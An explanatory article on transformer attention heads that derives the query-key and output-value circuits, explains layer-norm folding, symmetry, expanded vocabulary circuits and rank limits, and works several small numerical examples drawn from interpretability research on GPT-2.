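# Query-key and output-value circuits: splitting attention heads into where they look and what they move

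## Attention heads, residual vectors and the matrices inside a head

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and a large one contains thousands of heads. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. In it, each head has its own matrices of learned numbers, or weights, for computing queries, keys and values, and one output matrix follows all the heads in a layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rearranged the same arithmetic so that a head's weights enter only through two matrix products. The query-key product governs which tokens the head draws on, and the output-value product governs what it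 carries over from them. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computation from its weights.

The rearrangement is short, but it rests on the standard account of a head and on some linear algebra.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model takes in a text and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units into which a fixed procedure splits the text. Common words are often single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces such as "ing" or "pre". GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models from OpenAI, has become the usual test subject for this kind of work. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists its vocabulary size as 50,257 tokens and its maximum input length as 1,024 tokens.

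The model first turns each token into a vector by looking up a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. If $t_i$ is a column with a 1 in the row of the $i$-th token and zeros elsewhere, the lookup is the product $W_E t_i$. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position:

$$x_i = W_E t_i + p_i.$$

The model needs information about position because almost nothing in the attention formula depends on word order. Many later models use rotary embeddings instead of adding position to the token embedding. Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

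Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, with $d_{model}$ entries (768 in GPT-2 small). The model passes this vector through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). In each layer, a set of attention heads computes updates from the tokens' vectors and adds them to those vectors. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then does the same for each token separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

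After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) notes that GPT-2 uses the same weights for its unembedding and embedding matrices.

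Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Multiplication by $W_U$ preserves sums, so the logits split in the same way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this split and uses it to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. The split is exact except for layer normalization, a rescaling step discussed below.

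### One head, step by step

A head works on pairs of tokens, in which the destination token $i$ attends to the source token $j$. In an example from *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the destination "bank" places its weight on the source "river", which could help the model determine which kind of bank the text is about.

The head begins with three short vectors per token, each of length $d_{head}$ (64 in GPT-2 small): a query, a key and a value.

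$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then compares the destination's query with the key of each source by a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The attention score is this dot product on a reduced scale:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}.$$

The divisor is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{head}$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that drive learning, almost vanish. With 64 entries, the divisor is 8. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their formulas, which is harmless because a constant factor can be absorbed into $W_Q$.

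Next comes the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not see it, so the head sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax, which the head applies across all sources for one destination, then gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern; for each destination they are non-negative and add up to 1. What remains is to average the values with these weights and project the average back to full length:

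$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i.$$

The model adds $h(x)_i$ to the residual stream of the destination token.

A head small enough to follow by hand has $d_{model} = 2$ and $d_{head} = 1$. Let the text have two tokens with residual vectors $x_1 = (3, 1)$ and $x_2 = (1, 0)$, written sideways to save space, and let

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

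When the second token is the destination, the query is 1 and the two keys are 1 and 0, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The values are 3 and 1, and their weighted average is about 2.46. The head therefore adds about $(0, 4.92)$ to $x_2$. In this example, how strongly the head attends to a source depends on the source's second coordinate, and what it moves from that source depends on the first, though a head can also use the same part of a vector for both.

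The formulas above treat vectors as columns, with matrices acting from the left, and fix the shapes as follows.

| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | $d_{model}$ by vocabulary | 768 by 50,257 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_{head}$ by $d_{model}$ | 64 by 768 |
| $W_O$ (one head) | $d_{model}$ by $d_{head}$ | 768 by 64 |
| $W_U$ | vocabulary by $d_{model}$ | 50,257 by 768 |

Elhage and colleagues use this convention. Much of the literature, and most code, uses row vectors instead, as Phuong and Hutter (2022) note in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, though their own pseudocode uses columns. For example, Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, give the query matrix for the same model as 768 by 64. Transposing every matrix and reversing the order of every product converts one convention to the other.

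### Why the heads of a layer add

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all, and the heads in a layer run in parallel. In the original description, the layer stacks their 12 result vectors $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ into one vector of $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries and multiplies it by a single 768 by 768 output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. It seems that this matrix could mix the heads together, in which case it would make little sense to ask what any one of them does.

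Elhage and colleagues removed the worry by cutting the big matrix into vertical blocks of 64 columns, one per head. The first block only ever multiplies the entries that came from the first head, the second block those from the second, and so on:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h r^h.$$

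With two heads whose results are the single numbers 4 and 5, the stacked version reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 13 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the separate version gives $4 \cdot (2, 0) + 5 \cdot (1, 3) = (8, 0) + (5, 15)$, the same thing. Programmers stack the heads because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. For analysis each head has its own $W_O$, and its output is a definite vector that the layer adds to the stream.

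This independence holds only within a layer. Heads in later layers read the sum of everything written before them, so two heads that do not interact in layer 3 may well interact through a third head in layer 7.

Real heads also have biases, which are constant vectors that the model adds after each multiplication. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a value bias $b_V$ passes through the averaging unchanged and contributes the constant $W_O b_V$ regardless of where the head attends. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, therefore moves these constants out of the heads and into one output bias for the layer. Query and key biases, however, affect the attention scores. Franco and Crovella handle them with the usual trick of appending an entry that always equals 1 to every residual vector. An extra column in $W_Q$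 or $W_K$ then holds the bias, and the formulas without biases apply again.

### Layer normalization

Before an attention layer or MLP reads a token's residual vector, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Apart from the division, these steps apply the same linear map and shift to every input, so one can fold them into the neighbouring weights. For an attention head, one multiplies $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by the linear map once and adds the effect of the offset to their biases.

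In symbols, with $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the average, $\gamma$ for the scales and $\beta$ for the offsets, a weight matrix $W$ with bias $b$ becomes

$$W \, \text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \big(W \, \text{diag}(\gamma)\, C\big)\, x + (W\beta + b).$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ cannot be folded into the matrix because it differs from token to token. If we ignore biases, it divides the score of a pair by $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ and the value of a source by $\sigma_j$. This changes the size of these quantities, but the head still responds to the directions of the folded matrix.

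Whether the leftover factor can be ignored is partly an empirical question. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor with a fixed number throughout the GPT-2 family. They changed one normalization block at a time and trained the model further after each step, because removing all the blocks at once broke the models. On filtered web text, the prediction loss ended up about 0.09 higher for GPT-2 small, and 0.03 higher for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, than for the best version with normalization. Models of this class can therefore do nearly as well without it.

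The factor still matters in a model that has it. In the original GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues computed each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token while holding the final $\sigma$ fixed, then compared it with the change from removing the head's output, which also alters $\sigma$. The average gap was 49% of the average effect. Folding is exact, but treating $\sigma$ as a constant can cause large errors in individual contributions to the logits.

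### The linear algebra that recurs

A linear map sends vectors to vectors in such a way that the image of a sum is the sum of the images. Every matrix defines one. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends $(1, 0)$ to its first column, $(1, 2)$, and $(0, 1)$ to its second, $(2, 1)$, and these two facts determine what it does to everything else.

The same array of numbers can also serve as a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns one number, $a^T N b$, and is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. Take

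$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a^T N b = 2 a_1 b_2.$$

With $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$ the answer is 2, and swapping the two vectors gives 0. The order also matters in attention scores, where the first vector belongs to the destination and the second to the source.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, which is also the number of independent input directions it can respond to. $M$ has rank 2. The matrix

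$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1: all its outputs are multiples of $(1, 2)$, and it sends $(2, -1)$ to zero. Any column times any row (neither of them all zeros) gives a rank-one matrix like this.

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. $M$ sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, so its eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$. The matrix keeps an eigenvector's direction if the eigenvalue is positive and reverses it if the eigenvalue is negative. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues; here both are 2. Eigenvalues can also be complex. For example, a quarter turn of the plane has no real eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$.

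Eigenvalues compare a matrix's output with its own input, and they can miss a good deal. $N$ sends $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, hardly a trivial effect, yet both its eigenvalues are zero. Singular values measure size without asking whether the output resembles the input. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T,$$

where the $v_k$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the $u_k$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ (no relation to the standard deviation above) are never negative. Each term is a rank-one piece that responds to one direction and produces another. $N$ has singular values 2 and 0. Those of $M$ are 3 and 1, its eigenvalues without the sign.

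One identity saves a great deal of computing. Whenever both products make sense as square matrices, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. A product of a tall matrix and a wide one may be 50,000 by 50,000, while the product in the other order is only 64 by 64, and Elhage and colleagues recommend working with the small one. Singular values do not obey the rule. With

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

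the product $AB$ equals $B$ and has a singular value of 1, whereas $BA$ is zero. The difference is easy to overlook: Elhage and colleagues themselves reordered a product while computing a matrix's overall size, which depends on singular values, and had to publish a corrected version of the diagram.

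## How a head splits into a query-key form and an output-value map

Queries and keys affect a head only through its attention scores, and values affect it only through its output. Substituting their definitions into the formulas for the score and the output therefore removes all three short vectors and leaves two fixed matrices that act directly on residual vectors.

### Deriving the two products

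Without the constant divisor, the score is

$$
\begin{aligned}
q_i^T k_j &= (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) \\
&= x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j \\
&= x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because transposing a product reverses the order of its factors. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the query-key matrix, or QK matrix.

The output formula simplifies in the same way:

$$
\begin{aligned}
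h(x)_i &= W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j \\
&= \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \\
&= \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.
\end{aligned}
$$

$W_O$ can move inside the sum because matrix multiplication distributes over addition and each $A_{ij}$ is a number. We call $W_{OV}$ the output-value (OV) matrix.

In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, because the two matrices multiplied to form each one share a dimension of 64. Storing $W_{QK}$ in full would take 589,824 entries, six times as many as $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together, so software keeps the four original matrices. But interpretability research usually works with the products. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats each head's query and key matrices as one matrix before breaking it into smaller parts, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive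 Covariances* (2026) starts from the same formula for the score.

The two matrices have the same shape but are used differently. $W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form that takes the destination's and the source's vectors and returns a score, so doubling either vector doubles the score. $W_{OV}$ is a linear map that takes only the source's vector and returns another of the same dimension, which the layer can add to the residual stream.

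The difference matters when residual vectors are sums of contributions from earlier layers. If the destination's vector has three contributions and the source's has four, the score is a sum of twelve terms, one for each pair. The OV matrix turns the source's four contributions into four outputs.

Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues, who had already derived the same algebraic structure by following paths through stacked attention layers to study what such networks can express. They also point to Shazeer and colleagues' description of multi-head attention as one product of several arrays. They see their own contribution as using the algebra to interpret trained models.

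### A head worked by hand

Take a head with $d_{model} = 3$ and $d_{head} = 1$, and let

$$
W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The products are

$$
W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
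W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

So the score is the destination's first coordinate times the source's second coordinate, and the head copies the source's third coordinate into the destination's first. Suppose the text has three tokens with residual vectors $(0, 2, 5)$, $(0, 0, 7)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. The third token is the destination, and it can attend to itself and both earlier tokens.

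| Source | Score | Weight | $W_{OV} x_j$ | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 2, 5)$ | 2 | 0.787 | $(5, 0, 0)$ | $(3.93, 0, 0)$ |
| $(0, 0, 7)$ | 0 | 0.107 | $(7, 0, 0)$ | $(0.75, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.107 | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

The head adds about 4.68 to the destination's first coordinate. Most of this comes from the first token, even though the second token would contribute more at equal weight, because only the second coordinate distinguishes the sources' scores. If the 7 were a 70, all three attention weights would stay the same and the output would rise to about 11.39.

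### The symmetric and directional parts of the QK matrix

In the example, the score is 2 with the third token as the query and the first as the key, but 0 with the roles reversed. The causal mask rules out the reversed pair in this text, but another text could contain the same two tokens in the opposite order.

A head's $W_{QK}$ need not be symmetric. Symmetry requires $W_Q^T W_K = W_K^T W_Q$, which holds when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are identical but not in general. Asymmetry can be useful. For example, a head that links pronouns to earlier nouns should score nouns highly when the destination is a pronoun, but it need not score pronouns highly when the destination is a noun.

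Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$:

$$
W_{QK} = S + T, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^T), \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^T).
$$

Swapping the query and key tokens leaves the contribution of $S$ unchanged and flips the sign of $T$'s. In the worked head, each part contributes 1 to the score of 2, so after the swap they cancel and the score is 0. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) notes that scores are the same in both directions for all inputs exactly when $T$ is zero. A vector's score with itself comes only from $S$.

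Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) studied how training shapes these parts in *The underlying structures of self-attention*. They showed that when a model uses token $j$ to predict token $i$, the resulting update to $W_{QK}$ is proportional to $x_i x_j^T$. Encoder models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so either token in a pair can help predict the other. The two updates are roughly transposes of each other, which makes $W_{QK}$ more symmetric. GPT-style decoder models use only earlier tokens to predict later ones. Saponati and colleagues argue that this produces a few columns of $W_{QK}$ with unusually large entries. Column $k$ multiplies the $k$-th coordinate of the source vector, so a large column gives that coordinate a strong influence on the scores.

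Their symmetry score compares the sizes of the two parts,

$$
\frac{\|S\|^2 - \|T\|^2}{\|W_{QK}\|^2},
$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. It runs from $-1$ for a purely antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a symmetric one. (The formula they print has an extra factor of 2, which does not fit the range they give.) The median across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.00 for LLaMA3-8B. A second score compares rows and columns with unusually large norms, and is $-1$ when only columns stand out. It was $-0.58$ for GPT-2 and $-0.08$ for BERT-base.

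The contrast between encoders and decoders has exceptions. ModernBERT-base, an encoder, has a symmetry score of just 0.18, and the very small encoder BERT-tiny has a directionality score of $-0.79$. But when Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch in both encoder and decoder modes, the same difference emerged, which suggests that the training objective causes at least part of it.

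There are two reasons not to read these scores as descriptions of individual heads. Saponati and colleagues computed them on whole layers by summing the QK matrices of all the heads, but each head applies its own softmax and no head uses the sum. The directionality score also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, because a rotation can spread one large column over many. The same rotation would not change the symmetry score.

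O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, measured 9,512 heads separately in fourteen GPT-style models. For random $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the symmetric part of the query-key form has on average slightly more than half of the total squared size. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads exceeded this baseline. This can be consistent with layer scores near zero, because a head counts even if it is only slightly above the baseline.

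O'Desky also proved that, for almost every choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the symmetric part has exactly $2 d_{head}$ nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative, provided $d_{head}$ is at most half of $d_{model}$. In the worked head they are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Migliarini had earlier found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues by magnitude in one GPT-2 head were negative, and had suggested that negative eigenvalues made the head suppress itself. But every head O'Desky examined has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the presence of negative eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish a head that suppresses itself from one that doesn't.

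The sizes of the eigenvalues can still differ between heads. O'Desky classed 57% of the heads as leaning positive, 14% as leaning negative and the rest as close to balanced. A head that leans positive tends to give higher scores to pairs of similar vectors.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) gives some evidence on which part matters more to a model's predictions. Jamil and Kapadia split the QK matrices of 1,776 heads in five models, then cut down the parts in every head of GPT-2 Large. The model depended far more on the symmetric part. So even in a model that only predicts forwards, much of the useful matching between tokens seems to work in both directions.

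### Multiplying out to the vocabulary

Individual coordinates of the residual stream usually have no obvious meaning, which makes a 768 by 768 matrix hard to read. Elhage and colleagues got around this in models with one attention layer and no MLPs by extending both products to the tokens at either end. Leaving aside position and layer normalization, the vectors that such a head reads are just token embeddings, $W_E t_i$ and $W_E t_j$. The score and the head's contribution to the logits become

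$$
t_i^T \big( W_E^T W_{QK} W_E \big)\, t_j
\qquad \text{and} \qquad
\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \big( W_U W_{OV} W_E \big)\, t_j.
$$

The matrices in brackets are the expanded QK circuit and the expanded OV circuit. Each has one row and one column per vocabulary token.

In the expanded QK circuit, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the unscaled attention score when token $a$ is the destination and token $b$ is the source. In the expanded OV circuit, the entry in row $c$ and column $b$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $c$ if the destination puts all its attention on $b$. If the attention weight on $b$ is 0.3, $b$ contributes 0.3 times that amount.

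For a small example, suppose the vocabulary consists of three tokens, A, B and C, with the vectors of the worked head as their embeddings, and suppose the unembedding uses the same weights ($W_U = W_E^T$). Then

$$
W_E^T W_{QK} W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_U W_{OV} W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The 2 is the score that C, as the destination, gives A. The 5 is how much full attention to A would raise the logit of C, and the 7 is how much full attention to B would raise it. With the earlier weights, the head raises the logit of C by about 4.68.

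For a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded circuit has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched them for large values and found what they called skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token earlier in the text, the destination token, and the next token whose logit the head changes. In one case, the source "Israel" and the destination "K" raised the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams came from the way tokenizers split words. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but can be two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Some heads attended from "R" back to the full name and raised the logit of "alph". Many of the largest entries showed similar copying, in which a token raises its own logit or that of a close variant.

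The circuits are harder to read in a deeper model, where a head's input contains the outputs of earlier layers as well as the token embedding. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example from a 12-layer model that continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin unembedded the MLP outputs, they favoured recognizable groups of words, such as superlatives. The attention heads' outputs favoured unrelated tokens and placed "worst" below rank 44,000.

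### The effective embedding

GPT-2 models raise a further difficulty, because the embedding is often not the vector from which later heads learn a token's identity. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore replaced it with what they call the effective embedding. For each token, this is the output of the first layer's MLP when it receives the token's embedding with attention switched off. It depends on that token alone, so one can compute it once for the whole vocabulary. The expanded OV circuit becomes

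$$
W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).
$$

McDougall and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 small needs the original embedding after the first MLP. When they subtracted $W_E$ from the residual stream just after that MLP, the average prediction loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers can evidently do without the original embedding.

A likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding. If the embedding stayed in the stream unchanged, it would directly raise the logit of the current token, which is usually a poor guess for the next one. An MLP in the first layer can put the token's identity into other directions, where later heads can read it without this side effect.

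The right vectors can also differ between the two sides of the QK circuit. For one late head in GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues used the effective embedding for the source but the unembedding for the destination:

$$
W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).
$$

Each row then stands for a token the model is about to predict, rather than the token at the destination. For nearly every token in the vocabulary, the largest entry in its row was the one pairing it with itself. This pattern was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides. The head was therefore attending to earlier copies of the predicted token, which the usual expansion would have made hard to see. McDougall and colleagues caution that residual vectors in real text carry more than one token's worth of information, so even this version only approximates the head's behaviour.

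### How far "where" and "what" are separate

People often describe the QK circuit as determining where a head looks and the OV circuit as determining what it moves. Oskin adds that the QK circuit is readable and the OV circuit opaque. The QK circuit's readability is truer of an attention pattern on a given text, which anyone can plot, than of $W_{QK}$, the rule that produces patterns on all texts.

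Elhage and colleagues call the two operations completely separable. In their thought experiment, a model runs once while every attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, an attention-only model's logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the QK matrices have no effect. The separation is exact in the sense that, given $A_{ij}$, source $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to destination $i$, so two destinations that attend equally to the same source receive the same vector from it. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ also share no weights, so training can change either one without changing the other.

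When the pattern is free to vary, the two circuits interact because both read the same source vector, so a change to that vector can affect the score and the output together. In the worked head, suppose an earlier layer adds $(0, 1, 1)$ to the first source. This would raise the head's output by 0.79 through the value alone and by 0.18 through the score alone. Together, the two effects raise it by 1.09, which is more than their sum of 0.97. An experimenter who edits an earlier layer therefore cannot attribute the result to one circuit without freezing the pattern.

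A source's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other sources. If the second source changes from $(0, 0, 7)$ to $(0, 2, 7)$, its score rises to 2, and the weight on the first source falls from 0.787 to about 0.468 even though the first source's score has not changed. An entry in the expanded QK circuit gives a score for one pair of tokens, so it can't determine the attention weight without the other tokens available in the text.

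Scores from different destinations are not directly comparable, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores for the same destination. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 12, 10 and 10. The largest entries in the QK circuit may therefore come from rows where every entry is large. Comparisons within a row are safer, though Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to put different rows on one scale. The OV circuit has a milder version of this problem, because adding a constant to a whole column does not affect the prediction.

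### What one head cannot express

The separation also limits what a head can do. $W_{OV}$ acts on the source without any information about the destination, so the destination can change how much the head moves but not its content. Elhage and colleagues write the effect of a source $a$, a destination $b$ and a possible next token $c$ as

$$
f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c).
$$

The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. (The softmax makes the first factor depend on the rest of the text too, but it still does not depend on $c$.)

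Their example is a head that helps predict both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The source is "keep", the destination is "in" or "at", and the next token is "mind" or "bay". Suppose that "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" with weight 0.4, and that full attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 3 and that of "bay" by 2. The head then makes these changes:

| Destination | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
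|---|---|---|
| "in" | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| "at" | +1.2 | +0.8 |

The head also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Attention weights are never negative, so the second row is always a positive multiple of the first, and any choice of numbers that raises both correct phrases also raises both incorrect ones.

Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind among the large entries of their one-layer models. They thought the tradeoff was probably worthwhile, but they did not measure how much the errors increased prediction loss. They also expected other components to partly mask the errors in larger models. A second head is enough to fix this case. One head can attend to "keep" mainly from "in" and raise "mind", while the other attends to it mainly from "at" and raises "bay". Their outputs add, so the rows of the combined table no longer have to be multiples of each other.

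## The rank limit on what a head can match and move

A head can use only a small part of each residual vector. In GPT-2 small, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each reduce the vector's 768 numbers to 64, and whatever a matrix discards cannot affect the query, key or value it produces.

### Read and write subspaces

For any vector $x$, $W_{OV}x = W_O(W_V x)$ is a weighted sum of the $d_{head}$ columns of $W_O$, with the entries of $W_V x$ as weights. Every output therefore lies in the span of those columns, so $W_{OV}$ has rank at most $d_{head}$. The same argument applies to $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, whose outputs are weighted sums of the $d_{head}$ columns of $W_Q^T$.

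The entries of $W_V x$ are the dot products of $x$ with the rows of $W_V$. If $u$ is perpendicular to every row, then $W_V(x + u) = W_V x$, so adding $u$ to the source does not change what the head moves (apart from any effect on layer normalization). The head reads its values from the subspace spanned by these rows and writes to the subspace spanned by the columns of $W_O$. To compute attention scores, it reads the destination through the row space of $W_Q$ and the source through the row space of $W_K$. In GPT-2 small, each of these four subspaces has at most 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 704 dimensions perpendicular to it.

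The limit also shows in the number of weights. Together, the 98,304 entries of $W_O$ and $W_V$ determine all 589,824 entries of $W_{OV}$. $W_{OV}$ has slightly fewer than 98,304 degrees of freedom, because different pairs of $W_O$ and $W_V$ can have the same product.

Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio of $d_{head}$ to $d_{model}$ between 1/10 and 1/100, so heads can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared the OV subspaces of heads in one layer that attend to the previous token, weighting directions by how much they are used on real data. The heads overlapped a little in what they read but wrote to largely different subspaces, so heads with similar attention patterns may not be redundant.

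### What the limit costs

Scoring two tokens by the dot product of their residual vectors, $x_i^T x_j$, would require $W_{QK}$ to be the identity matrix, which has rank $d_{model}$. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) uses this example to show what a low-rank head cannot express. For any such head, some nonzero $u$ satisfies $W_K u = 0$, so a source equal to $u$ gets a score of 0 from every destination, including one identical to it. The paper also reports experiments on in-context regression, in which a model has to infer a numerical relationship from examples in its input. Transformers across a range of sizes failed at this task unless $d_{head}$ was nearly as large as the dimension of the examples.

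A head with a low rank can still match many different tokens. Suppose every token has a different unit vector in the plane. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any other is smaller, so a rank-2 matrix is enough for every token to match itself best. The GPT-2 head that McDougall and colleagues studied does something similar for nearly all of 50,257 tokens with a rank of at most 64. However, with such a low rank, raising the score of one pair also changes the scores of others.

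Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, traced the problem to the usual practice of dividing $d_{model}$ among the heads, which makes each head narrower as more are added. They proposed setting $d_{head}$ equal to the length of the input. A text of $n$ tokens gives an $n$ by $n$ table of scores, which cannot have rank above $n$, so a head with $n$ dimensions faces no rank limit on its scores. But current models accept inputs with far more tokens than any practical head has dimensions. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of 0.6 billion parameters with heads of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions on inputs of 32,000 tokens, and argues that head width still matters.

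### Effective rank

The bound follows from the architecture and holds for any weights. It does not tell us how evenly a trained head uses its 64 dimensions, because rank counts a singular value of 0.001 the same as one of 10. Measures of effective rank take the sizes into account, and there are several in use:

- the number of singular values needed to reach some share, often 90%, of the sum of their squares (also called the energy or variance);
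- the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square;
- the entropy-based rank, $\exp(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all.

These measures give 1, 1.11 and 1.75 for a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, so results that use different measures are not directly comparable.

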